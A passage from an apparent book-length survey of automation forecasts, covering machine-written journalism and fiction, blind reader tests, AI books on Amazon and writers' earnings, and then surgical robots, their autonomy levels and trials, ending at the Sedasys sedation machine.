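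The Pulitzer forecast was wrong. No program had won by 2016, and none has since. Hammond still thought the prize a worthy goal in 2016, but a more distant one, according to Northwestern Engineering's *NY Times Spotlights Hammond's Narrative Science*. His company had 70 customers by then, mainly in businesses such as finance and consulting. Claude de Loupy, whose French company Syllabs sold similar software, predicted that no robot would win a Pulitzer, but that a journalist would win one "by using robots" (MediaShift, 2016). Two winners in 2024 disclosed that they had used machine learning in their reporting, so de Loupy was right if that counts as using robots.

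Hammond's 90 per cent forecast is due in April 2027. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used a program that detects AI-generated text to check 186,507 articles published on 1,528 newspapers' websites between June and September 2025. The program labelled 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and another 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share would have to rise tenfold in about twenty months to meet the forecast.

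The estimate depends on the detector, which two of the researchers had developed. It flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 articles, a tiny part of the roughly 17,000 it flagged. It may miss more machine-written articles than it wrongly flags. Because it was built to recognise the prose of language models, it may also count older template stories as human writing, though Hammond would have included them.

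AI text was most common in weather reports, at 28 per cent, and weather also suits templates. But the figure was 16 per cent for science and technology and 12 per cent for health, where few stories could be written from a table of data. AI text appeared in 1.7 per cent of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent of articles in smaller ones. Opinion pieces in three national newspapers were about six times as likely to contain AI text as their news articles, mostly because of guest writers such as politicians and executives. The newspapers' veteran columnists hardly used it.

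The newer software also makes errors that a template can't. A template can repeat a wrong number from its data, but it can't invent a quotation. Russell and colleagues found invented or false claims, including made-up quotations, in 41 of 100 articles labelled as AI-generated, compared with 5 of 100 labelled as human. Newspapers have also become less open about using the software. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* reprints an Associated Press report on Apple that ends by naming the company whose software generated it and the source of the data. Of 200 sampled articles that the detector flagged in 2025, only seven disclosed any use of AI.

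Hammond's figure could come true without any reporter losing work, because he did not specify which stories to count. A newspaper that publishes 100 articles by its staff and adds 900 automated reports on house prices and school football has reached 90 per cent. The Associated Press had probably reached that share for earnings reports by 2015. The forecast will almost certainly be wrong for American newspapers as a whole in April 2027. When a radio interviewer asked Hammond in 2012 whether he had been joking about the Pulitzer, he said, "If I am wrong, I'm wrong about the timing." Without its date, his forecast cannot be proved wrong, and neither can John Diebold's forecast of a three-day working week.

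## Writing by language models, and what happened to writers

Kristian Hammond's company needed journalists to write templates before its software could produce a story, but language models need none. From its release in November 2022, ChatGPT wrote passable essays, poems and press releases on request. Within three years, creative writing graduates in blind tests preferred some machine-written passages to those of their peers. Writers' earnings have fallen in some markets and hardly changed in others.

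### Learning to write without rules

A language model is a program that estimates, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. (Most models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) Developers train it on existing text, word by word, with a penalty that depends on the probability p it gave to the word that really came next:

penalty = −ln(p)

Suppose the text reads "The nurse handed the surgeon a" and the next word is "scalpel". If the model gave "scalpel" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. The training program then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make "scalpel" more likely. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty would be only 0.7. The program repeats this over trillions of words. To write, the model picks a word using its estimated probabilities, adds it to the text and estimates again.

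A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text, so nobody has to state a rule or label an example. To reliably predict the last word of a rhyming couplet, it has to pick up something about rhyme, and to predict the verdict of a film review, something about tone. Polanyi was right that writers know more than they can tell, but they had left billions of pages showing what they knew. In the love letters generated by Christopher Strachey's program in 1952, nothing in one sentence affected the next, whereas in a language model thousands of earlier words can affect each new one.

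Prediction alone does not produce a useful writer. A model trained only in this way continues a text instead of answering it, so a request for a press release might lead to a list of similar requests. Developers therefore adjust the model to people's preferences. They ask people which of two answers is better, and train a second model to give every answer a score, r, so that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

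P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, people should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers with higher scores, while limiting how far it drifts from its original estimates. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model adjusted this way to those from an unadjusted model more than a hundred times its size.

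This method avoids Margaret Boden's objection that a programmer would need a clear statement of our creative values. It requires only that people judge which of two poems is better, which they can do even if they can't explain why.

Other features of writing helped too. Developers had a huge supply of examples, not all of it obtained legally. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) cites a judge's finding that Anthropic had acquired at least five million books from one pirate library and two million from another. The finished product is a computer file, so the machine doesn't have to do any physical work, and another draft costs almost nothing. The client can also read a draft and discard it, which a patient can't do with an operation. A model that writes one good slogan in ten is useful to anyone who can recognise the good one.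 It is much less useful for work where reading the draft doesn't reveal faults such as invented quotations.

### Blind comparisons with human writers

The best-known test of machine poetry appears in Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They showed 1,634 people with no special training ten poems each, some by famous poets and some by ChatGPT, and asked which were which. The participants did slightly worse than chance, and were more likely to judge a poem human-written if it was by ChatGPT. In a second experiment, readers rated ChatGPT's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

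Porter and Machery think that ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied with a paper titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). The two views are compatible, since casual readers may enjoy easy, banal poems. The test was also weaker than the one Alan Turing described in 1950, because readers could not question the poet about its choice of words.

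Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared how casual and trained readers judged human and machine writing. They asked 28 writers with a master of fine arts (MFA), the American degree in creative writing, to write up to 450 words in the manner of an acclaimed author such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. Readers saw pairs of passages, one human and one machine-written, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

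In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows the chance that a reader chose the machine's passage.

| What the machine had | Question | MFA writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions only | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Training on the author's books | Better written | 58% | 70% |
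| Training on the author's books | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The researchers mostly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. When readers choose the machine 74 per cent of the time, its odds are 74 to 26, or 2.85, and the human writer's are 26 to 74, or 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8, although readers choose the machine only about three times as often as the human writer. The percentages in the first two rows come from reversing this calculation.

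The trained writers reversed their judgement after the model was fine-tuned. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, identified 97 per cent of the machine's passages in the first round, before fine-tuning, and 3 per cent in the second, after it. In the first round, the more confident Pangram was that a passage came from a machine, the less the writers liked it. This relationship was much weaker among general readers. The writers therefore seem to have disliked certain features of standard chatbot prose, such as clichés, that fine-tuning removes. Some of these features may come from preference training, which rewards whatever most raters like, though the experiment did not test this.

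General readers leaned towards the machine's writing overall, but any two of them agreed on quality about as often as if they had been guessing. Their verdict is therefore less solid than it looks from the percentages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, general readers scored 0.08 in the first round and 0.12 in the second, while the writers scored 0.41 and 0.67.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report a version of the contest with 131 lay judges and a larger swing among the experts. The experts chose the human text in 82.7 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and the machine's in 62 per cent afterwards. In interviews, the writers described losing confidence in their own taste after learning which texts they had preferred. But each text was only 450 words long, followed detailed instructions about content, and imitated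 a style that somebody else had invented. The results show that a machine can match a trained writer at imitation, which is only part of an author's work.

The results are less striking when the human writers are amateurs. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories that people had written in response to prompts on an internet forum and 100 written by five language models. People rated all 200 blind on eleven qualities, each out of 5. The machines scored 3.27 for creativity and the humans 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The machines scored clearly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. A language model used as a judge gave every machine-written story the full 5 for creativity, which is a good reason to distrust tests in which one model marks another.

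Language models do even better at short functional writing. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared AI-generated titles with the published ones for 50 articles in leading medical journals and preferred the AI's in 61.8 per cent of their choices.

### Long books, sameness and new facts

In 2025 Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon wrote that no model could yet keep a plot and its themes together over many thousands of words, but expected this to be "merely a matter of time". The evidence from 2026 suggests rapid but uneven improvement. Raters in *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) gave book-length machine texts more than 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency, but they read only five passages from each book and agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask chatbots to write, concludes that models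 still struggle to reproduce the immersive experience of a novel.

Some researchers now give the model a structured record of its characters and their world, which it uses as it writes. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), readers scored stories written this way 84.5 out of 100, against 80.1 when the model was given all the earlier text instead. The structured record improved mostly style and creativity, while the simpler method scored slightly better on keeping the world consistent. The comparison covered only 15 stories.

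Commercial writers are already using language models. Coral Hart, a South African romance novelist, says she has published 370 AI-generated novels since February 2025 and can now "draft the whole book in one sequence". According to Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, she uses several models because each has its faults. For example, she finds ChatGPT good at dialogue but terrible at prose.

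Sameness is harder to fix, and blind tests of paired passages can't detect it, because readers may still prefer a story that resembles a thousand others to the one it is paired with. For *StoryScope* (2026), researchers generated 51,336 stories and recorded their narrative choices, such as how the plot unfolds, separately from their style. A program then tried to identify which of six sources had written each story. It scored 68.4 out of 100 using narrative choices alone, compared with about 17 for guessing, and only 77.3 when style was added. Removing a chatbot's verbal habits would therefore leave most of the evidence of a story's source.

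*Fabula* (2026) lists objections from writers who work with these models, which include repetition, stock plots and predictable, moralising endings. The essayist Gwern Branwen found that many stories in a 2026 contest for AI-written fiction could be read as allegories about powerless AIs that deserve more freedom. Most judges hadn't noticed, since each was reading one story at a time. Branwen's comments were reposted by networked on the forum Hacker News, in *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*.

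Language models also have trouble reporting new facts. A model can summarise what people have written, but it can't attend a council meeting, and when it lacks a fact it may invent a plausible one. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list on which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. A freelance writer had compiled it with a chatbot and had not checked the titles. In May 2026 readers discovered that some of the citations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, did not exist, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026). Bestselling authors told *Wired* that publishers were pushing AI tools on them that produced made-up quotations, according to The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors*. Invented quotations are harder for editors to catch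 than dull prose because they have to be checked.

### Machine-written books on sale

Anyone can publish an e-book on Amazon without an editor's approval, so machine-written books appeared there first. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel studied about 10 million Amazon e-books. NBER's summary of their results, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), reports that new releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. According to FlowingData (2026), Amazon said that its own figures showed less growth but would not release them. FlowingData also reports that Reimers and Waldfogel had expected romance to be the most affected genre but found that it was non-fiction.

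Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's quality by how many readers rated it. Average quality fell, but the 200th-best new book in a typical category and month became better because there were so many more books. They found no clear improvement among the top 100. They estimate that readers would have been 13 per cent worse off if quality had fallen without an increase in the number of books, but that the extra choice left them about 5 per cent better off.

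In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained the full text and daily Amazon sales of 14,419 self-published novels. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20 per cent of the novels. Those novels earned 11.3 per cent of the revenue and made up 10 per cent of the top 5 per cent by early sales. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026, and the most successful of them sold 80,431 copies in a year.

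Their most quoted comparison is that the catalogue grew 38-fold in three years while revenue grew only ninefold. This overstates the increase in publishing, because the count starts with books released in January 2023, and even a steady rate of release would have multiplied it 13-fold. Their comparison of each book's first three months on sale is fairer, and it shows that revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres between 2023 and 2025. Among novels with no detected AI text, it fell in seven, so unsold machine-written books lowering the average can't explain the drop.

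The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where human-written books earned 35 per cent more. AI text had reached that genre last and spread least there, which suggests that machine-written books caused the losses elsewhere, but the genre may simply have been in fashion. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are observational. Their count of AI-assisted novels could also be too low, given how easily fine-tuned text evaded the same detector in 2025.

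A machine may have written *Daggermouth*, a romance by H. M. Wolfe that spent months on *USA Today*'s bestseller list, but this is disputed. The AI detector Pangram reportedly classed about 60 per cent of the text as AI-generated. Simon & Schuster paid a seven-figure sum for the novel and its sequel, according to Annabaa's *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*, an Arabic translation of an article by Will Oremus in *The Atlantic*.

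Wolfe denies using AI, and Oremus conceded that there was "no definitive proof". The computer scientist Mohit Iyyer told Oremus that a wholly human book was extremely unlikely to get such a score. Readers on TikTok called the article a witch hunt, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) quotes one who pointed out that a familiar story is not the same as an artificial one. Even if the detector is right, a person would have written the rest of the book and decided what to keep, so the case would not settle the forecast that AI would write a bestseller by 2049.

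Large publishers have dropped novels on suspicion alone that AI had written them. Somers reported in *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated* (2026) that Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026. Ballard blamed an acquaintance who had edited the text. Minotaur, part of Macmillan, then cancelled a $2.4 million contract for an unpublished novel by Jerry Valade, according to the OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026). Minotaur couldn't establish who had written the manuscript, which left the copyright in doubt. Neither publisher is known to have objected to the quality of the writing.

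### Freelancers, translators and salaried writers

The clearest evidence of lost work comes from websites where clients hire freelancers. Economists compare how work that ChatGPT can do and work that it can't changed after its release, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose posts for writing jobs fall from 1,000 a month to 750, while posts for manual-intensive jobs fall from 1,000 to 950. If writing posts had fallen at the same rate as manual ones, there would be 950 of them. The actual figure is 21 per cent lower, and that is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

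Demirci and colleagues found that figure for writing and coding jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's release, as *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports. Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers on the site Upwork and found about 2 per cent fewer contracts a month and about 5 per cent lower earnings in the occupations most affected. Demirci's team counted what clients asked for rather than how individual freelancers fared, and a freelancer who loses one kind of job can take another. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, notes that highly rated freelancers lost work too, though not always by a statistically significant amount.

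Translators seem to have done worse than most. Teutloff and colleagues estimated in 2025 that demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, had fallen by 20 to 50 per cent relative to its earlier trend. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) adds that short jobs were affected most. Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared American cities with different levels of Google Translate use between 2010 and 2023, and estimated that without the tool there would have been about 28,000 more translating jobs. The number of translators still grew, but more slowly, so a simple count would have missed the effect.

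The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members about AI in early 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36 per cent said they had already lost work to it and 43 per cent said it had reduced the value of their income. People who have lost work are more likely to reply, so the figures are probably too high for the profession as a whole.

Studies of the whole labour market find much smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish workers' reports of using chatbots to official records of their pay and hours, in occupations that included journalism and marketing. Two years after ChatGPT's release they found no effect on either, and could rule out any larger than about 2 per cent. In a later study, cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, they concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for falling employment among young Danes.

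The difference makes sense, because a job on a freelance site is often a single task. A client who gets a product description from a chatbot no longer needs the freelancer, whereas a marketing officer who drafts faster still has campaigns to plan and colleagues to consult. An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the output of customer-support staff at one American company by 15 per cent on average, and helped the least experienced most. But most of the freelance studies cover only the first year or two after ChatGPT's release, and the models have become far better since.

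### Which writing tasks machines have taken over

In the table, "taken over" means that most buyers now accept machine text with little or no editing.

| Task | Position in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and weather reports | Taken over | Template software did much of this before 2020 |
| Rough translation between major languages | Taken over | Models match an untrained bilingual person |
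| Short, cheap copy for websites and adverts | Largely taken over | Fewer writing jobs on freelance sites |
| Titles and summaries | Shared | Raters preferred AI titles in 61.8 per cent of choices |
| Translation for publication | Shared | Many professionals edit machine drafts |
| Genre fiction | Shared | A fifth of sampled self-published novels contain substantial AI text |
| Newspaper articles | Mostly human | Russell and colleagues detected AI text in about 9 per cent |
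| Literary novels | Human | Models match trained writers only in short passages |
| Interviews and first-hand reporting | Human | Models can't witness events and sometimes invent quotations |

The third row is the least certain, because clients who stopped posting jobs may be writing the copy themselves with a chatbot. In that case, the client and the chatbot share the task, and the freelancer is no longer involved.

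### How the forecasts about writers turned out

The forecasts that writers' work was safe from automation were wrong about what machines would be able to do. Autor, Levy and Murnane, and later Frey and Osborne, who gave writers a 4 per cent probability of computerisation, assumed that somebody would have to state the rules of good prose before a machine could write it. The AI researchers' date of 2049 for a machine to write a bestseller looks too late, and the dates around 2030 that later respondents gave look more realistic.

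Eloundou and colleagues were closer in 2023, when they rated writers among the most exposed occupations, though they made no claim about job losses. Companies and newspapers still employ writers, so it has been wrong so far to read those scores as a forecast that writers would disappear. But freelancers and translators have lost enough work to show that the fear was reasonable. The effect on writers' jobs depends largely on how much more text people buy as it gets cheaper.

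In 2023, Frey and Osborne forecast that there would be as many writers as before but that established ones would earn less. This fits the book market better than the other forecasts do. More people now publish novels than ever, and novels with no detected AI text earn less each in most genres. The forecast fits freelance writing less well, because clients are offering fewer jobs as well as lower pay. Frey and Osborne also did not foresee how much established authors would gain from using AI tools. Authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have increased their output, and Reimers and Waldfogel find that they still write many of the better books.

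Lower pay can hurt a writer as much as losing a job, but job counts don't record it. According to Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, the independent romance novelist Jess Michaels told *The New York Times* that her sales had fallen sharply as ChatGPT improved. Her books are still on sale, and official statistics would still count her as an author.

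## What machines took over in the operating room

Robots entered operating rooms in 1985. Most still move only when a surgeon moves a handle. A few cut tissue by themselves, mainly bone and the cornea (the clear front of the eye), following a plan that a surgeon has approved.

### Forecasts about surgery

The best-known early forecast was a "satirical prophecy" that Bates (1970), a doctor in Lansing, Michigan, wrote for the magazine *Medical Economics* about a family doctor's day in January 2001. Over a video link, the doctor watches "surgical technicians" remove a gallbladder in 20 minutes, an operation that used to take her father an hour and a half. Electrical anaesthesia, bloodless surgery and tissue glue have made it little harder than "dressing a chicken". Patients walk to the operating room and back, and usually go home the same evening.

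Bates was right that patients would go home the same evening, as many now do, but wrong about how this would happen. In the late 1980s surgeons began to remove gallbladders through a few small cuts, using a camera and long instruments. This laparoscopic, or keyhole, surgery had spread "with great rapidity" by March 1991, before any trial had compared it with open surgery, according to *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1991). The operation usually takes closer to an hour than 20 minutes, anaesthetists still use drugs, and surgeons have not handed the work to technicians. Bates also expected a chemical cure for cancer by 1985. When the magazine reprinted the article, he joked that he had at least got the last paragraph right, in which doctors still can't cure the common cold.

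Bates's operating room has no robots. When surgeons and engineers began to build surgical robots, they promised a lot but gave few dates. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported a doctor named Young as saying that a robot for brain biopsies at a hospital in Long Beach, California, would soon be state-of-the-art equipment in neurosurgery. He hoped to use it later on ruptured discs and torn ligaments, and to remove brain tumours with a laser. Several companies now sell biopsy robots, but this took much longer than Young's "soon" suggested.

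In the 1989 Los Angeles Times article *Doctor Seeks to Develop Robot to Perform Surgery*, the surgeon Steve Charles promised a robot "more precise than the most precise watchmaker or surgeon ever was". He also hoped that surgeons would operate on patients thousands of miles away. Surgeons in New York did so in 2001, when they removed the gallbladder of a patient in France, but nearly all surgeons who use robots still sit a few metres from the patient.

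The forecasts with dates were mostly about keyhole surgery. In the 1990s, Dobson's *Your life in the hands of a robot* reported a prediction that keyhole operations would outnumber open ones in most specialities by the end of the century. According to MD&DI's *When Less Is More* (1998), the London surgeon John Wickham, who coined the term "minimally invasive surgery", said that surgeons who made large cuts "certainly should become extinct in the next 20 years". He expected specialists with endoscopes and X-ray guidance to take over their work.

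Gallbladder surgery did change that much. According to a column on MDedge, a medical news site, surgeons finish their training having done perhaps 5 open gallbladder removals and 105 keyhole ones. But surgeons still open the body for organ transplants and many cancers and injuries, so Wickham's forecast had not come true by 2018. Even shorter-term forecasts were hard to check. *Surgeon predictions on growth of minimal invasive therapy* (Bloom, de Pouvourville and colleagues, 2000) compared leading surgeons' 1992 predictions with published rates for 1997, but had enough data for only 12 operations.

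### Six levels of autonomy

"Robotic surgery" can mean a machine that copies a surgeon's hand movements or one that operates alone. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy to distinguish such machines, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | da Vinci |
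| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or restrains a tool that the surgeon controls throughout | Mako, which stops a surgeon from cutting outside the planned area of bone |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out one task after the surgeon starts it | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a strategy, which a person chooses or approves | TSolution One, which plans and mills a cavity in bone |
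| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | Disputed |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation with no person involved | None |

Reviewers apply the scale differently. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, have no level 0 and put da Vinci at level 1. Reviewers disagree more about machines that drill or mill bone to a plan. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at level 3. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a 2026 review, puts dental robots that drill the jaw at level 2. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery.

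The last rating is too high under the 2017 definitions. Gumbs and colleagues consider only whether the machine or the surgeon's hand alters the tissue, whereas Yang and colleagues also consider who makes the medical decisions. A robot that mills a cavity the surgeon designed makes no medical decisions. Anyone who forecasts "level 4 surgery by 2035" would therefore have to name the scale, because otherwise the forecast could already count as true.

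### Machines that carry out a plan

The Long Beach robot, named Ole, was a factory arm that cost $35,000. On 11 April 1985 it helped take a tissue sample from the brain of a 52-year-old man, according to *Robot-assisted stereotactic brain biopsy*. A computer used X-ray slices of the head to calculate the probe's path, Highfield explained in *Ole* that December. The arm then held the drill and needle at the right angle while doctors pushed them in, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in *Surgical robotics archives* (2020).

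The angle matters because a small error grows with depth. A needle that goes in one degree off course misses by about 1.2 millimetres at a depth of 70 millimetres (70 × tan(1°)). An arm that locks in position avoids the drift of a human hand. Ole took over aiming the instrument, while the doctors still chose the target and drilled.

The robot ROBODOC cut the thigh bone in hip replacements. Some artificial hips have no cement and hold only if bone grows onto them, so the cavity in the bone has to fit the implant closely. Surgeons normally shape it by hammering in a rasp. According to *Evidence for robots* (Shenoy and Nathwani, 2017), Howard Paul, a vet in Sacramento, and the orthopaedic surgeon William Bargar had the idea of using a robot in 1986. Factory robots repeated one job, but a surgical robot would have to cut a different cavity for each patient within a couple of hours. One of the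 developers told the Californian magazine *Comstock's* that he nearly gave up before IBM offered help. Russell Taylor, a researcher at IBM, had created a language for programming robots.

The operation had four main steps:

1. The surgeon scanned the thigh bone and used a computer to choose the size and position of the implant.
2. In the operating room the surgeon exposed the bone, and the team clamped the leg. The robot located metal pins in the bone, which let the computer match the scan to the real leg.
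3. The robot milled the cavity while the surgeon watched.
4. The surgeon inserted the implant and closed the wound.

ROBODOC first operated on a patient in 1992, in Sacramento. Larry Maas, an administrator at the hospital, expected "major applications, not just for orthopedics", according to Sutter Health's *How a Robot Made Medical History in Sacramento 30 Years Ago*. The later trials were disappointing. Shenoy and Nathwani describe one in which Honl and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to the robot or to ordinary surgery. The robot failed in 18 per cent of attempts, and surgeons had to finish by hand. When it worked, it positioned the implant more accurately and left the legs closer to equal length. These patients scored better on hip function after a year, but not after two.

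Patients in the robot group also dislocated their new hips more often. Surgeons operated again on 8 of the 61 because of repeated dislocation or a bad limp, and on none of the 78 in the other group. Muscle damage may be part of the reason, since patients had weaker hip muscles after surgery with a similar robot, CASPAR, in another trial. The robot shaped the cavity well, but a good hip depends on more than that. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not clear ROBODOC for hip replacement until 2008, according to a chronology from the Vattikuti Foundation.

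Bellemans and colleagues used an active robot on 25 knees and placed every implant within one degree of the target, but they abandoned the method because it was slow, complicated and very expensive.

Laser eye surgery has been much more successful. In the 1980s surgeons treated short sight by cutting slits in the cornea by hand. Now the surgeon enters the correction and docks the eye to the machine, as Gumbs and colleagues describe. One laser cuts a thin flap, and a second removes tissue underneath it in a programmed pattern. The depth at the centre is roughly

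d = S² × D / 3

where d is in thousandths of a millimetre, S is the width of the treated area in millimetres and D is the correction in dioptres, the unit on a glasses prescription. For a correction of 3 dioptres over 6 millimetres, d is 36, about a fifteenth of the thickness of the cornea. Each pulse removes roughly a quarter of a thousandth of a millimetre, which no surgeon could do with a blade.

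Radiation machines destroy a tumour without opening the body, so treating a brain tumour this way doesn't require a robot that can open a skull. A robot arm or a rotating frame aims beams from many directions so that they cross at the tumour. If 100 beams each deliver 0.2 units of radiation, the tumour gets 20 units and healthy tissue in the path of one beam gets 0.2, ignoring what the tissue absorbs on the way. Doctors plan the dose and supervise while the machine delivers it.

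### Why bone and cornea came first

Herbert Simon had expected machines to take over wherever people could simplify the surroundings, and surgeons did this for operations on bone and the eye. Bone is rigid, so a clamp and a few pins let the robot locate every part of it. An eye moves, but a docking ring or a tracking camera corrects for that. Surgeons can plan the whole operation in advance, because bone and cornea keep their shape except where the machine removes tissue. They can also check the result with a scan or an eye chart.

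A bowel has none of these advantages. It slides, stretches and bleeds, and as soon as a surgeon pulls on it, a plan based on an earlier scan no longer fits. Robots that learn from examples have begun to deal with this, but the machines in ordinary use are designed to avoid the problem. The prostate is a partial exception because it stays roughly in place. Dobson described a robot at Guy's Hospital in London that would remove prostate tissue "automatically", cutting the operation from an hour to about 25 minutes. It never came into general use. AquaBeam, which the FDA first cleared in 2017, does a similar job with water.

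In a few operations, these machines removed the need for a surgeon's dexterity by moving a stiff tool along a calculated path. They did not match that dexterity, which Frey and Osborne had listed as a bottleneck to automation in 2013.

### The da Vinci system and its trials

The most widely used surgical robot makes no decisions of its own. According to *Robotic Surgery*, it grew out of American military and space research on operating remotely on patients on battlefields and in spacecraft. Frederick Moll and Robert Younge founded Intuitive Surgical in 1995 to develop one of the resulting designs. According to *Robotic Surgery in Urology*, surgeons in Belgium first used a prototype on a patient in 1997, to remove a gallbladder.

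With da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console, looks at a magnified three-dimensional image from a camera inside the patient and moves two handles. A computer uses these movements to control small instruments with jointed wrists, which bend in ways that ordinary keyhole instruments can't. The computer can also scale the movements down. At a ratio of three to one, a hand movement of 15 millimetres moves the instrument 5 millimetres, and a tremor of 0.3 millimetres shrinks to 0.1. This is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements moment by moment.

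Hospitals bought the da Vinci surgical robot before anyone had shown that it was better. A Dutch report, *Da Vinci Surgery* (2011), describes its use for removing cancerous prostates as promising but costly, with "as yet unproven superiority" over the alternatives. The report lists prestige, competition with other hospitals and the belief that new technology is progress among the reasons for buying the robot.

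Two large randomised trials in rectal cancer have since compared robotic with ordinary keyhole surgery. In the ROLARR trial, which Jayne and colleagues published in 2017, surgeons switched to open surgery in 8.1 per cent of 236 robotic operations and 12.2 per cent of 230 keyhole ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The robotic operations took about 37 minutes longer and cost about £980 more per patient, excluding the price of the robot. The REAL trial, with about 1,200 patients in China, had results more favourable to the robot. Within three years the cancer had returned in or near the pelvis in 1.6 per cent of the robotic group and 4.0 per cent of the keyhole group. REAL's surgeons had more experience with the robot, which may explain some of the difference between the trials. A benefit in rectal surgery, a difficult operation in a narrow space, doesn't show that the robot is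 worth using for gallbladder removal.

Forecasters were too optimistic about the cost of robotic surgery. Scientific American's *Silicon Surgeons* reported that experts believed robotic help would make surgery safer and more precise, "yet less costly". According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, surgeons used da Vinci robots in more than 3.1 million operations in 2025, up 18 per cent in a year, and Intuitive, which makes the robots, had revenue of $10.1 billion. That is about $3,300 an operation, which hospitals pay on top of the surgeon's time.

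The da Vinci robot has spread widely without replacing surgeons, because each operation needs one at the console throughout. If a robotic operation takes longer, the surgeon does fewer in a day. The robot did take over some of the assistants' work, such as holding the camera. The forecast that machines would take surgeons' jobs has not come true so far. In 2024 the Association of American Medical Colleges projected that the United States would be short of 10,100 to 19,900 surgeons by 2036, which is not what we would expect if machines were replacing them. The projection depends on assumptions about demand from an ageing population, and the association represents medical schools, which gain from training more doctors.

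Lee and colleagues searched American regulators' records from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. They rated 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The level 3 machines mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 had published clinical test data with their applications.

This is a count of products, so da Vinci, which has been used in millions of operations, counts the same as a machine that few hospitals own. A count of operations would put an even larger share at the bottom of the scale. But the level 2 and 3 machines on the list include no eye lasers or radiation robots, and adding those would raise the share of operations in which a machine does the cutting or burning. No one seems to have published a newer count. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still gives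 the same shares, 86 per cent at level 1 and 6 per cent at level 3.

### Sedasys

Sedasys, a machine for sedating patients, did threaten the anaesthetist's job. Most Americans having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera) receive a sedative. If the sedative is propofol, which works and wears off quickly, an anaesthetist normally gives it, because too much can stop a patient breathing. Sedasys gave propofol through a drip while monitoring oxygen, breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and whether the patient responded to prompts. It had alarms and safety locks, and the doctor doing the examination or a nurse could run it.

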